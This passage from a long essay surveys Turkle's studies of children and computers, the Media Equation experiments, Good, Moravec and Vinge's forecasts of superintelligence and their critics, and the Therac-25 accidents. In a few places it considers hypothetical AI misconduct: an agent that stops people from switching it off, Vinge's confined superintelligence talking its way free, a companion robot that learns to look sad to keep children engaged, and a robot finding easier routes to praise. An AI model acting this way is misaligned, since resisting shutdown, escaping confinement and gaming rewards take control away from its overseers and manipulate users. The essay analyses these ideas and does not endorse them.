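Turkle also thought that children explained computers in psychological terms because there was so little to see inside them. A child who opens a wind-up car finds a spring, but one who opens a computer toy finds a chip, some wires and the batteries. *Cyborg Babies and Cy-Dough-Plasm*, which takes her research into the 1990s, again gives this opacity as the reason children treat computers as psychological machines.

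The children's psychological reasoning about the machine became more refined with age. Twenty-five of them brought up cheating unprompted. The youngest mostly reasoned from body parts, saying that Merlin could not cheat because it had no hands, or that it could because it had tiny eyes. Of those aged nine and over, 80 percent talked about what it knew or intended. Many older children then decided that computers could think but not feel. Among those over eight who said how computers differed from people, 88 percent mentioned feelings. Turkle found this less reassuring than many adults would, because she worried that children who attributed thinking to the machine and kept feeling for themselves would end up with a shallow idea of both.

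### Hackers and AI researchers

In the early 1980s "hacker" meant a virtuoso programmer, and the hackers Turkle met at MIT organised their lives around the university's large computers. Weizenbaum had compared such people to compulsive gamblers. Minsky defended them as no different from poets or artists devoted to their work. Turkle thought the word "addiction" failed to capture how alive and exciting hackers found their work. But she also thought that most poets explore ambiguous feelings, where a hacker would look for something simpler.

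In Turkle's account, hackers wanted control. Joe, 23, had once been as obsessed with the violin, but his fingers limited what he could play. Any idea he had for a program became a challenge he could win the same night. Anthony, an MIT senior, described "sport death," the practice of pushing mind and body past their limits, and feared that hacking was draining him of his humanity. Alex spent fifteen hours a day at the computer and felt telepathic with it. He told Turkle that he certainly did not think of it as a person, but that this did not mean "that I don't feel it as a person there."

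AI researchers used programs to explain minds as well as to show what machines could do. Newell and Simon, for example, gave people the sum SEND + MORE = MONEY, in which each letter stands for a digit, and asked them to think aloud while they solved it. Most people start by finding that M must be 1, because two four-digit numbers cannot add up to 20,000 or more. S must then be 9, or 8 if the column to its right carries a 1, and people deal with this uncertainty in different ways. Newell and Simon wrote programs that reproduced each person's steps, including the false starts.

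If a program can explain how someone solves a puzzle, it is easy to go on to describe that person as a program. At a party for new faculty, Turkle met a cheerful computer science student who could not see why people were arguing about whether machines could think. "I'm a machine and I think," the student said. That morning, one of Turkle's psychotherapy patients had also called himself a machine, but to express emptiness and despair. Turkle came to think that, for the culture around her, whether people had always thought like machines was a more important question than whether machines would ever think like people.

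### What makes an object evocative

Turkle called the computer an evocative object, one that "fascinates, disturbs equanimity, and precipitates thought." She compared it to a boy of about thirteen who came out of the woods near a French village in 1800, unable to speak. A doctor tried for seven years to teach him language and failed. The boy's case gave people something definite to argue about when they debated whether nature or society makes people what they are, though it did not settle the question. Turkle thought the computer did the same for arguments about mind, because it stood on the border between things and people.

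Two of her college students show how this works. In the first month of a programming course, Steve saw how a program could appear to act on its own, and began to suspect that his own sense of freedom was an illusion. Paul had the same thought but rejected it, and came to think of himself as everything a computer was not. The course led both students to think about free will without determining what they concluded.

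An object can be evocative without deceiving anyone. Weizenbaum's students and colleagues knew that ELIZA understood nothing, yet Turkle found that many users avoided remarks that would make it talk nonsense. They were protecting the illusion that it understood them, which suggests that they knew it was an illusion. Lucy, a five-year-old whom the other children bossed around, talked into the loudspeaker of her Speak and Spell, a talking spelling toy, and called the loudspeaker its ear. She described the toy as "a little alive," and Turkle thought that she wanted it to be alive.

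A machine also does not need a mind to be evocative. Turkle wrote that the computer's effect did not depend on whether AI researchers would ever succeed. Merlin could start an argument about consciousness among six-year-olds, but the same program did not provoke adults, because nearly all of them know how to play tic-tac-toe mechanically. Whether an object is evocative therefore depends on who is looking at it, and the effect can wear off. Turkle (2004) observed that describing the mind in computational terms had been controversial twenty years earlier but had since become banal. The Independent's *They Are Our Future* describes later children who readily accepted that a machine could think and have a personality, and who no longer worried about whether it was alive.

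### Being polite to a computer

An interviewer who asks a child whether a toy is alive may suggest the idea to the child. Researchers at Stanford University studied people's reactions to computers without asking such questions. According to Schechtman, they took a well-established finding about how people treat one another and repeated the experiment with a computer in place of one of the people.

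Their best-known experiment is about politeness. Students are usually kinder about a lesson when the teacher asks for their opinion than when somebody else does. Clifford Nass and his colleagues had 30 people do a task on a computer that communicated in text, then asked them how well it had done. Some participants answered on the same computer, some on an identical one, and some with pencil and paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably than the others did, and their ratings varied less. A second study, with another 30 people and computers that talked, had the same result.

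Using an identical second computer was a clever design. If participants were trying to spare a programmer's feelings, they should have been just as kind on the second machine, which presumably had the same programmer. But if the participants were evenly divided, each group had only about ten people, and a few unusually generous ones could have made a difference.

The same group looked for other social rules. Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, a seminar talk, reported that even people who knew a lot about computers gave more weight to praise of a computer's performance when it came from elsewhere than when it came from the computer itself. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, used a few simple cues to give computers dominant or submissive personalities, and found that their 48 participants responded to the computers much as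 they would to people with those personalities.

Byron Reeves and Nass summarised the research in their 1996 book *The Media Equation*. Dourish, in a review of the same name, gives the equation as "media equals real life." Reeves and Nass held that people respond to social cues without thinking and deny doing so when asked. Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994), in *Computers are social actors*, had already argued that such responses do not come from a belief that computers are human. Alex's remark about feeling a person there without believing in one fits this argument well. But if the participants held no such belief, their politeness is weak evidence that they attributed minds to the computers.

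Later experiments found limits to the equation. In Schechtman's own study, all participants had a typed conversation with the same scripted program, but those who were told it was a person in the next room made much more effort to establish a relationship than those who knew it was a program. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment for *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) and found that people were no longer polite to the machine. She suggested that the effect may hold only for new technology, which would also explain why Turkle's toys stopped puzzling children.

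In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming had 410 people rate a language model's mental capacities and then make decisions that they could revise on its advice. People who thought the model more intelligent followed its advice more, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience, such as emotion, tended to follow it less. Like Turkle's older children, these adults distinguished thinking from feeling.

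### Unreliable, but not therefore false

As with Winner's stories of rebellious machines, explaining why people attribute intentions to a machine does not show that it has none. If people are polite to a computer because of where it stands in the room, that can show only that their politeness is a poor guide to whether it has intentions. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to conclude that a claim is false because of why people make it.

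Suppose twenty out of a hundred talking machines choose their actions to reach some goal. People respond to the voice, so they say "it's trying to do something" about 80 percent of the machines of each kind, which comes to 16 that have a goal and 64 that do not. The remark doesn't help identify the machines with goals, because one in five of the machines described this way has a goal, the same proportion as in the whole hundred. But anyone who dismisses all eighty remarks as projection will be wrong about 16 machines. To find those 16, an observer has to examine the programs, or block what each machine is doing and see whether it finds another way to the same result.

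Merlin attracted both kinds of remark. Six-year-old Laura complained, "It tries to make me lose." Alex, another six-year-old (not the hacker), was sure that the noise the toy made when it won was a gloat, though the manufacturers had intended it as sympathy. Both children were frustrated, and both described the toy as if it were a person. But Laura's description would help her predict Merlin's next move, because the toy was following a strategy that blocked her whenever it could, while Alex's would not help him predict anything about the game.

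### The toy that would not switch off

Turkle said she was interested in how theories of the mind as a program captured people's imaginations, not in whether they were true. She took the same approach to people's fears of machines. The first American version of Speak and Spell had a mode in which it called out ten words for the child to repeat, and the program did not check the "Off" button until it had finished all ten. The makers found the mistake only after it was in the chip, and decided that correcting it would cost too much.

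When Laura tried to turn the toy off partway through, it kept talking. She pressed several other buttons, then covered as many as she could with both hands, and panicked. Seven-year-old Paul was startled too, but he opened the back and took out the batteries. Other children gathered round and took turns at what they called killing the Speak and Spell. Turkle compared Laura's alarm to that of an adult who has always assumed people can pull the plug on a computer and suddenly has reason to doubt it.

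Unlike the cleaning agent, the toy had no goal that staying on would help it achieve. A child who saw either machine ignore its button might be equally frightened and say the same thing, so researchers could not tell the machines apart by studying children's reactions. Removing the batteries, as Paul did, might reveal the difference. Speak and Spell never protected its batteries, however often the children removed them, but an agent that could predict what Paul was about to do might keep its back to the wall to stop him. Correcting how the toy read a button would fix it, but the agent would need a different objective or a reason to let people switch it off.

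Turkle directly raised the question of a machine's own aims at the end of her chapter on hackers. She quoted the psychoanalyst Bruno Bettelheim, who had treated an autistic boy who believed that machines ran him. Bettelheim had asked whether machines might be "working away for their own ends which we no longer know or control." Turkle used his question to explain why people found hackers so disturbing, but she did not ask there whether any machine had such ends or how anyone would find out. She therefore only partly supports the common claim about these critics. She took the fear of a machine's objectives seriously as a feeling, but neither shared it nor argued against it.

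Answering Turkle's own question sometimes requires looking at a machine's objectives. In a 2004 epilogue to the book, she described Kismet, a robot head at MIT that moved its eyebrows, lips and ears and babbled in response to people's tone of voice. She expected people to become attached to machines that behaved like children in need of care. Suppose a company sells such a robot and scores its program by how many minutes a child spends with it. The program may learn to make the robot look sad whenever the child gets up to leave. The child could tell an interviewer that she stays because the robot would miss her, but the interviewer would have to find out about the score to learn why the robot looks sad at that moment.

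## Visions of machine transcendence read as ideology

Turkle recorded people's fear that machines might be working toward ends of their own. Several scientists in the same decades expected machines to do so, and some looked forward to it. Their critics, mostly historians and philosophers, read these forecasts as ideology, meaning ideas held because they serve a wish or an interest. This reading fits some forecasts much better than others, so it helps to start with what the forecasters wrote.

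### What the visionaries predicted

The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In the year of Wiener's lecture on automation, Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. The result might be utopia or human extermination, depending on how the machines handled things. Good located the danger in the machine's objective about as plainly as Wiener did, writing that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings."

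In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good considered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that machines might turn out to have feelings. He foresaw that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead. To prevent conflict between rival machines, he wanted there eventually to be only one, controlled by the United Nations. He did not consider whether a machine that could refuse to design a successor might also refuse to obey the United Nations.

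His best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965), is more urgent. It opens by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." The writer James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition. Barrat also found a note Good wrote about himself in 1998, in which he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction" because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

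Robert Jastrow, a physicist who directed a NASA institute, was calmer. His 1978 *Time* essay, *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, discusses the computer pioneer John Kemeny's prediction that people and computers would live in symbiosis, with people supplying the electricity and spare parts. Jastrow thought the partnership would be short, because computers were improving fast while the human brain had not grown in 100,000 years. He expected a new species, probably made of silicon, to surpass humanity, but judged from the history of life that it would take about a million years to evolve. He did not discuss what goals it might have.

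Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, thought machines would overtake people within decades and that people should be glad. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, argues that even machines no smarter than people would win any competition with them, because machines cost less to make and maintain, work tirelessly and can live in space. In mixed societies beyond Earth, the humans would become "a parasitic drag." Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, describes the machines as obedient slaves that threaten human existence "however benevolent," because they can occupy the same ecological niche, so his argument does not depend on what the machines want.

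In his later work *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected robots to make more and more decisions for themselves and so to develop "a volition and purposes of their own." He explained how a robot cook might learn. The robot has several ways of doing each step of a recipe, and each way has a number for how desirable it is. When the robot bangs its elbow, a "pain" program lowers the numbers for whatever it has just done, and when a task goes well, a "pleasure" program raises them. Its owner could also train it by saying "good" and "bad." Moravec did not consider that a clever robot might find easier ways to hear "good" than cooking well.

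In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that humanity would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny." He welcomed this because the robots would inherit human culture, though not human genes. In the magazine profile *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt asked him how it would happen. Moravec said the robots' goals would at first be "imitations of ours," but if a company went bankrupt and abandoned a robot research station in space, the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife."

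Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was much more frightened. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon after. He objected that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own idea. An ultraintelligent machine, he argued, would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge thought extinction was possible and might not be the worst outcome, since superhuman minds might keep human-like ones as components. He also thought immortality might be achievable. He admitted he would sometimes prefer to view these events from a thousand years away.

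Vinge argued that nobody could safely lock such a machine up. He imagined a person confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. The prisoner would eventually give them "helpful advice" that incidentally set the prisoner free. The example makes it plausible that a fast thinker could escape, but the prisoner wants to escape because the prisoner is human, and Vinge gives no separate reason why a machine would want to. Wiener's comparison with Greek slaves had the same gap. The cleaning agent suggests one possible reason, since an agent may collect more dirt if nobody can switch it off.

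### What the critics thought the visions were for

Theodore Roszak, a historian of the 1960s counterculture, argued in *The Cult of Information* (1986) that computer companies, the armed forces and universities all gained from an inflated idea of what computers could do, and that grand promises helped AI researchers get funding. Moravec unintentionally gave this some support in his 1976 essay, where he wrote that his colleagues had stopped mentioning how underpowered their computers were, partly because admitting it might make AI look impractical and lose it funding. So funding did affect what researchers said about their prospects. It is harder to believe that forecasts of human obsolescence brought in many grants, especially for Moravec, whose robot took five hours to travel 90 feet in 1979.

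The philosopher Mary Midgley's *Science as Salvation* (1992) examines the prophecies that scientists make in popular books, such as John Barrow and Frank Tipler's suggestion that intelligence will spread through the universe. She argues that these prophecies lack scientific evidence, that they promise the meaning and the victory over death that people used to seek in religion, and that they encourage contempt for the body and the Earth. Vinge fits her description quite well. He cites Barrow and Tipler when he discusses immortality, and ends by agreeing with the physicist Freeman Dyson that God is what mind becomes when it has passed beyond human comprehension.

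In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), David Noble, whose research on machine tools Winner had used, traced this hope back a thousand years to medieval monks who came to see the useful arts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. Noble found the same hope among people who worked on atomic weapons, space flight, AI and genetic engineering, and he thought it made them careless of other people's needs. There is some evidence that AI researchers shared this hope. Brad Leithauser's *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), a review of *Mind Children*, quotes one who thought immortality was close and feared he belonged to "the last generation to die."

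N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who had trained as a chemist, began *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with Moravec's most famous story. A robot surgeon opens a conscious patient's skull and writes a program that simulates a small clump of neurons. The patient presses a button to switch between the neurons and the simulation. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and starts on the next one, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer.

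Hayles asked how an intelligent man could believe that a mind might be separated from its body in this way. She answered with a history of cybernetics, in which mathematicians had defined information as a pattern that stays the same whatever carries it. She also thought that Moravec had kept an old ideal, the individual who owns and controls himself, and merely made him immortal. The patient's button supports her reading. But Moravec also predicts that people will swap so many memories that "the very concept of you will become fuzzy," which fits poorly with a fantasy of self-preservation.

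In "Are Humans Obsolete?" (2002), Winner criticised advocates of posthuman successors for presenting a political choice as the next stage of evolution. Moravec and Vinge both wrote this way. Moravec argued that if the United States stopped developing technology, the Soviet Union or its own trading partners would overwhelm it. Vinge wrote that progress toward superhuman machines would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of them. If that is right, the people who build the machines bear little responsibility for them. Weizenbaum had condemned this sort of reasoning for years, and according to Platt he called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

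The charge that the visionaries excused themselves from present duties is only partly fair to Moravec. He told Platt that designing intelligent machines and the laws to control robot-run corporations would be "the most important thing humanity ever does." He also wanted to tax those corporations to give everyone a pension from birth. But he expected the best minds of the twenty-first century to work on the laws, which left him free to build robots in the meantime.

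### The argument from origins

The critics differed about what the visions were for, but readers can draw the same conclusion from all of them:

1. A belief is suspect if it grew out of religious longing or serves the interests of the people who hold it.
2. The belief that machines will surpass and replace people has such origins.
3. So nobody needs to answer it as a prediction.

Midgley and Hayles did not rely on this argument alone, since both also thought the visionaries were mistaken about minds and bodies. Without such further reasons, the argument is another case of the genetic fallacy. The space programme reached the Moon even if, as Noble thought, a longing for heaven helped to drive it.

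Both sides can use this type of argument. Turing suspected in 1950 that many people rejected the idea of thinking machines because they could not bear to lose humanity's commanding position. He thought this objection did not need refuting, and that "consolation would be more appropriate." He may have been right about their feelings, but he still had to answer their other objections, and he spent much of his paper doing so.

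A more careful version of the critics' argument keeps the suspicion and gives up the conclusion. Most readers cannot check a forecast about machines in thirty years' time, so they have to decide how far to trust the forecaster, and his hopes are relevant to that. Good was a Bayesian, a statistician who treats probabilities as degrees of belief that people should revise as evidence comes in. The Bayesian rule shows how big the discount should be:

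odds after the forecast = odds before × P(he predicts it | it is true) / P(he predicts it | it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance of superhuman machines within thirty years, which is odds of 1 to 4. A disinterested expert would predict them 80 percent of the time if they were coming and 20 percent of the time if they were not. His forecast is four times as likely if they are coming, so it raises the reader's odds to 4 to 4, or 50 percent. An expert who longs to live forever might predict them 90 percent of the time if they were coming and 75 percent if they were not. His forecast is only 1.2 times as likely if they are coming, so it raises the reader's estimate to about 23 percent. She should mostly ignore his forecast, but his hopes give her no reason to lower her estimate to zero.

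The visionaries' record gives some reason for a discount.

| Forecaster | Year | What he expected | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | Machines that can design better ones, by 1978 | 16 years |
| Moravec | 1976 | Machines that think as well as people, in 10 years | 10 years |
| Moravec | 1978 | "Truly smart" machines by 2010 | 32 years |
| Moravec | 1991 | Robots that reason like people, 2030–2040 | 39–49 years |
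| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence, 2005–2030 | 12–37 years |

The first three dates passed without such machines, and the last two periods are not over. Moravec later admitted that his early assumptions had been too optimistic. Platt had told Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and Vinge gave definite dates so that people could hold him to them.

It does not follow that fear of death caused the mistakes. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a similar idea on a collection of published AI predictions. If forecasters were hoping to be saved, their predicted dates should tend to fall just before the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala did not find this pattern. Many forecasters put AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever their age, and the experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. These findings cast doubt on the dates, but they don't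 support the religious explanation of them.

A writer's suspected motives are also a reason to discount only the claims that readers have to take on trust. A reader who suspects Moravec of wanting to live for ever can still check each step of his 1978 calculation of what it would cost to match a brain. He estimated that a brain has 40 billion neurons that can each switch a thousand times a second, which made it about a million times as powerful as the computer most AI researchers used. Ten million dollars could buy a machine a hundred times faster than that computer, so matching a brain would take 10,000 such machines, at a cost of a hundred billion dollars. The price of computing was falling tenfold every five years, so after twenty years it would be 10,000 times lower and the whole system would cost ten million dollars.

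People did check Moravec's hardware estimates. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. Some thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than Moravec had assumed, in which case computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. At the rate of progress he gave in 1991, a thousandfold every twenty years, closing the gap would take about 20 years on the first estimate and 67 on the second. This disagreement is about neurons, and nobody can settle it by studying the history of monasticism. Moravec's weakest step was to assume that software would more or less keep up, and a critic can point that out without discussing his motives.

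### The critique since 2024

The best-known recent version is "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism, which hopes to improve humans through technology, to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to the eugenics of the early twentieth century and argue that they drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do almost any intellectual task. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that technology billionaires' plans for superintelligence and space colonies are scientifically weak and give the billionaires a noble reason to ignore everyone else's problems. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna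 treat promises of salvation by AI and warnings of extinction as two forms of the same hype. The 2026 *Technology and Society* article that criticised Bernie Sanders also belongs to this revival, though it objects more to talk of inevitability than to religion.

In 2023 James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing as left-wing futurists, complained that early versions of the TESCREAL argument resembled a conspiracy theory and ignored a long socialist tradition of similar hopes. The philosopher David Chalmers had already addressed Good's argument directly in 2010. He restated the intelligence explosion as a short series of premises and asked what might make each one fail, including the possibility that capable machines would not want to build better ones.

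Forecasts about AI have become harder to explain by the forecasters' interests, because not everyone who now warns about AI hopes for something from it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make current systems possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Bender and Hanna can answer that even a warning advertises how powerful the product is. That may well be true of a warning from a company that sells AI. But if enthusiasm, alarm and resigning from the company all count as advertising, nothing a forecaster does could be evidence against the explanation.

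Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on anybody's motives. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a statement of what it should do and under what conditions. Nobody can write such a statement for a machine meant to do everything, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building systems with definite, limited purposes. Good could have accepted this argument without giving up any of his hopes. He wanted machines to aim to serve human beings, and somebody would have had to define that service before anyone could check whether a machine was providing it.

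## Responsibility and the source of danger

When an inadequately tested machine injures someone, people ask what caused the injury, what has to change to prevent another one, and who is to blame. Writers of the 1980s and 1990s often treated an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three, and the word "responsible" made this easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal responsibility, which requires only a causal link to the harm, from liability, which typically requires fault as well. A storm can be causally responsible for a power cut, for example, but it can't be liable for one. Neither sense covers the source of danger, which is whatever has to change to prevent the harm.

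### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine for cancer. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, installed eleven in American and Canadian hospitals. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no government held an official investigation. So most of what is known about the accidents comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which reconstructed them from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

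The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam with about a hundred times the current. This beam struck a target to produce X-rays, and a filter then absorbed most of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, nothing weakened it. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, circuits and mechanical devices that kept the beam off when something was wrong, regardless of what the software did. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on checks in the software, which a single programmer had written.

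On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and returned the cursor to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and a fault made it check for corrections only at the start of that time. It therefore kept the X-ray settings, while a separate routine read the corrected letter and moved the turntable into position for electrons. The screen displayed "beam ready," and she turned the beam on.

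The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one the operator had ordered. The reading was low because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. Harmless stoppages were common, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the 180 his doctors had prescribed. He died five months after the accident. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction with another patient, who died within three weeks.

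A different fault caused an overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While an operator was setting up a treatment, the program kept adding one to a number, and checked the turntable only if the number was not zero. It stored the number in a single byte, which can't hold anything above 255, so every 256th addition brought the number back to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at one of those moments. The beam came on with the turntable in a position intended only for a lamp that helps aim the machine. The patient, who should have received 86 rads, may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer, and died in April from complications of the overdose.

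The other three patients survived their overdoses, though one soon died of her cancer. The first, in Marietta, Georgia, lost a breast and the use of an arm.

AECL handled the early reports badly. When the physicist at the Marietta hospital asked whether the machine could produce an unspread electron beam, AECL's engineers told him three days later that it could not. AECL blamed the second overdose, at Hamilton, Ontario, on a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It claimed its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The Yakima hospital reported a first injury in January 1986, a year before the overdose described above. AECL replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The staff believed AECL partly because of its claim about the repair. Hospitals had no legal duty to report accidents, so they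 mostly learned of one another's injuries by word of mouth.

Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, found the first fault. He and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type.

### Causes, remedies and blame

Both programming faults caused overdoses, but Leveson and Turner thought it nearly useless to attribute the accidents to a software error. Their best evidence is that the Therac-20 contained the same fault that killed the two patients at Tyler. At the University of Chicago, fuses in a Therac-20 blew up to three times a week whenever new students practised on it, and a physicist eventually connected this with the unusual ways they edited the screen. The interlocks kept the beam off, so the fault did no harm beyond the blown fuses.

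AECL's first remedy was to tell hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. This blocked the sequence that had led to the Tyler deaths, but would not have fixed the counter fault at Yakima. The plan that the US Food and Drug Administration finally approved in 1987 also included interlocks on the turntable and a separate circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes already planned after Tyler would have prevented the 1987 overdose at Yakima, where nobody had yet installed them. AECL drew up those changes before anyone knew about the counter fault, so engineers can remove a danger without knowing everything that might cause it.

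| Factor | What it contributed | What changing it would have prevented | Who was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's quick correction | It triggered both Tyler overdoses | Those two overdoses | Hardly the operator, whose trainers had told her an overdose was virtually impossible |
| The fault in checking for corrections | It left the X-ray settings in place | Those two overdoses | The programmer, and managers who required little testing of the software |
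| The one-byte counter | It skipped the turntable check at Yakima | The 1987 overdose | The same people |
| The missing hardware interlocks | They let software faults reach patients | Overdoses from many faults, including unknown ones | AECL, which chose to omit them |
| The dismissed reports | They kept hospitals from suspecting the machine | Probably some of the later overdoses | AECL, and lawmakers who had exempted hospitals from reporting |

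AECL is more to blame for the later accidents than for the first, because by then others had recommended a specific safeguard. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check on the turntable's position in September 1985, six months before the first overdose at Tyler. Canada's radiation regulator asked for the same thing that November, but AECL did not install the check.

The programmer is easier to blame. He left AECL in 1986, and lawyers never managed to question him about his training. But punishing him would have left every Therac-25 as dangerous as before. *The Search to Affix Blame*, a guide for teachers of computer ethics, warns that finding a culprit feels like finding an explanation. The Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Socio-technical Analysis* advises students to look beyond the programmer's mistakes to the whole system, from the machine to the law on medical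 devices.

The lesson about interlocks did not spread far. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

### Why nobody answers for the harm

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed the Therac-25 in two articles (1994, 1996) about why people so rarely answer for harm done by computers. She described four barriers to accountability and returned to them with co-authors in Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022).

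She called one barrier "many hands." A programmer, several managers, a hospital physicist and an operator all contribute to an accident, and each can blame the others. In *The many-hands and many-causes problems*, Reinhart distinguishes this from cases in which harm comes from a combination of factors that nobody anticipated. The Therac-25 accidents involved both. Many people had worked on the machine, and the Tyler deaths required a typing error, a fast typist, a programming fault and a missing interlock to coincide.

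Another barrier is the belief that bugs are inevitable. If all software has bugs, a fatal one can seem to be nobody's fault. Leveson and Turner agreed that there would always be another bug, but concluded that nobody should build a machine in which a single bug can kill. The inevitability of bugs excuses a programmer who missed one error in thousands of lines, but a manager who removed the interlocks is more to blame because bugs were to be expected.

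A third barrier is using the computer as a scapegoat, as when a bank clerk tells a customer that the computer made a mistake and the conversation ends there. The last is "ownership without liability," in which software companies claim their programs as property but use licences to disclaim responsibility for what the programs do. AECL fits this only partly, because it kept its source code secret from the hospitals but was a defendant in lawsuits over the overdoses. At least two of the suits ended in settlements.

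Nissenbaum proposed clearer standards of care for programmers, and strict liability, under which a producer pays for the harm its product causes even if no one can show that it was careless. These proposals mainly concern blame and compensation, but they also affect safety, because a company that expects to pay for overdoses has a reason to fit interlocks. However, they don't help the company work out which part to change. For example, AECL could have compensated every patient promptly and still believed that a switch was at fault.

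Cooper and colleagues argue that systems trained on data create new forms of these barriers. An error in such a system may not come from any line of code a programmer can correct, which makes it even easier to call the error unavoidable.

### Commitments

Terry Winograd, who had written one of AI's best-known language programs, and Fernando Flores, a former finance minister of Chile, gave a reason not to blame the computer. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), they argued that speaking is a way of making commitments. Suppose someone says there is water in the refrigerator and, when a thirsty friend can't find any, explains that it is in the cells of the eggplant. His statement is true, but he has let his friend down, and the friend can demand an explanation and trust him less in future. Winograd and Flores held that a computer cannot make commitments and can only convey those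 of the people who made it or use it.

On this account, the words "beam ready" at Tyler were AECL's assurance to the operator, whether or not anyone at AECL thought of them that way. A company has no more of a mind than a computer does, and it can make commitments only because the law recognises it and people act and pay on its behalf. If a law allowed programs to sign contracts, somebody would still have to keep them. So Winograd and Flores were right about where a complaint should go, though their argument does not help anyone predict what a program will do next.

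Some people blame computers anyway. Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, interviewed 29 computer science students, all men, at a Californian university. They asked each student about a computer system that gives a cancer patient too much radiation and another that rejects a qualified job applicant. 79 percent of the students thought computers could make decisions, and 45 percent thought computers could have intentions. Six students (21 percent) consistently blamed the computer for the error.

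The students' reasons are more informative than the 21 percent figure. When they blamed the computer, 96 percent of their reasons concerned its part in the events that led to the harm, whereas 80 percent of their reasons for blaming people concerned a failure to meet reasonable standards, such as negligence. The six students who blamed the computer seem to have used the language of blame to describe what caused the harm, and most of them might have agreed that a computer cannot be negligent. The sample is too small and uniform to show how common such answers are.

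Friedman and Millett recommended that designers use the system to communicate that a person is responsible for the consequences. Displaying a manager's name, for example, would help an injured patient find someone to complain to, but it would not have prevented the radiation overdoses at Tyler.

### Could a machine be responsible?

In "Attributing Responsibility to Computer Systems" (1985), the philosopher of science William Bechtel suggested that some computers might deserve a share of the responsibility. He said this depends on whether a computer's internal states are about the world, as a person's beliefs are, or are only symbols that its users interpret. He thought a system that adapts to its surroundings could have states that are about the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Terrell Bynum gave a similar account of intention in the same year.

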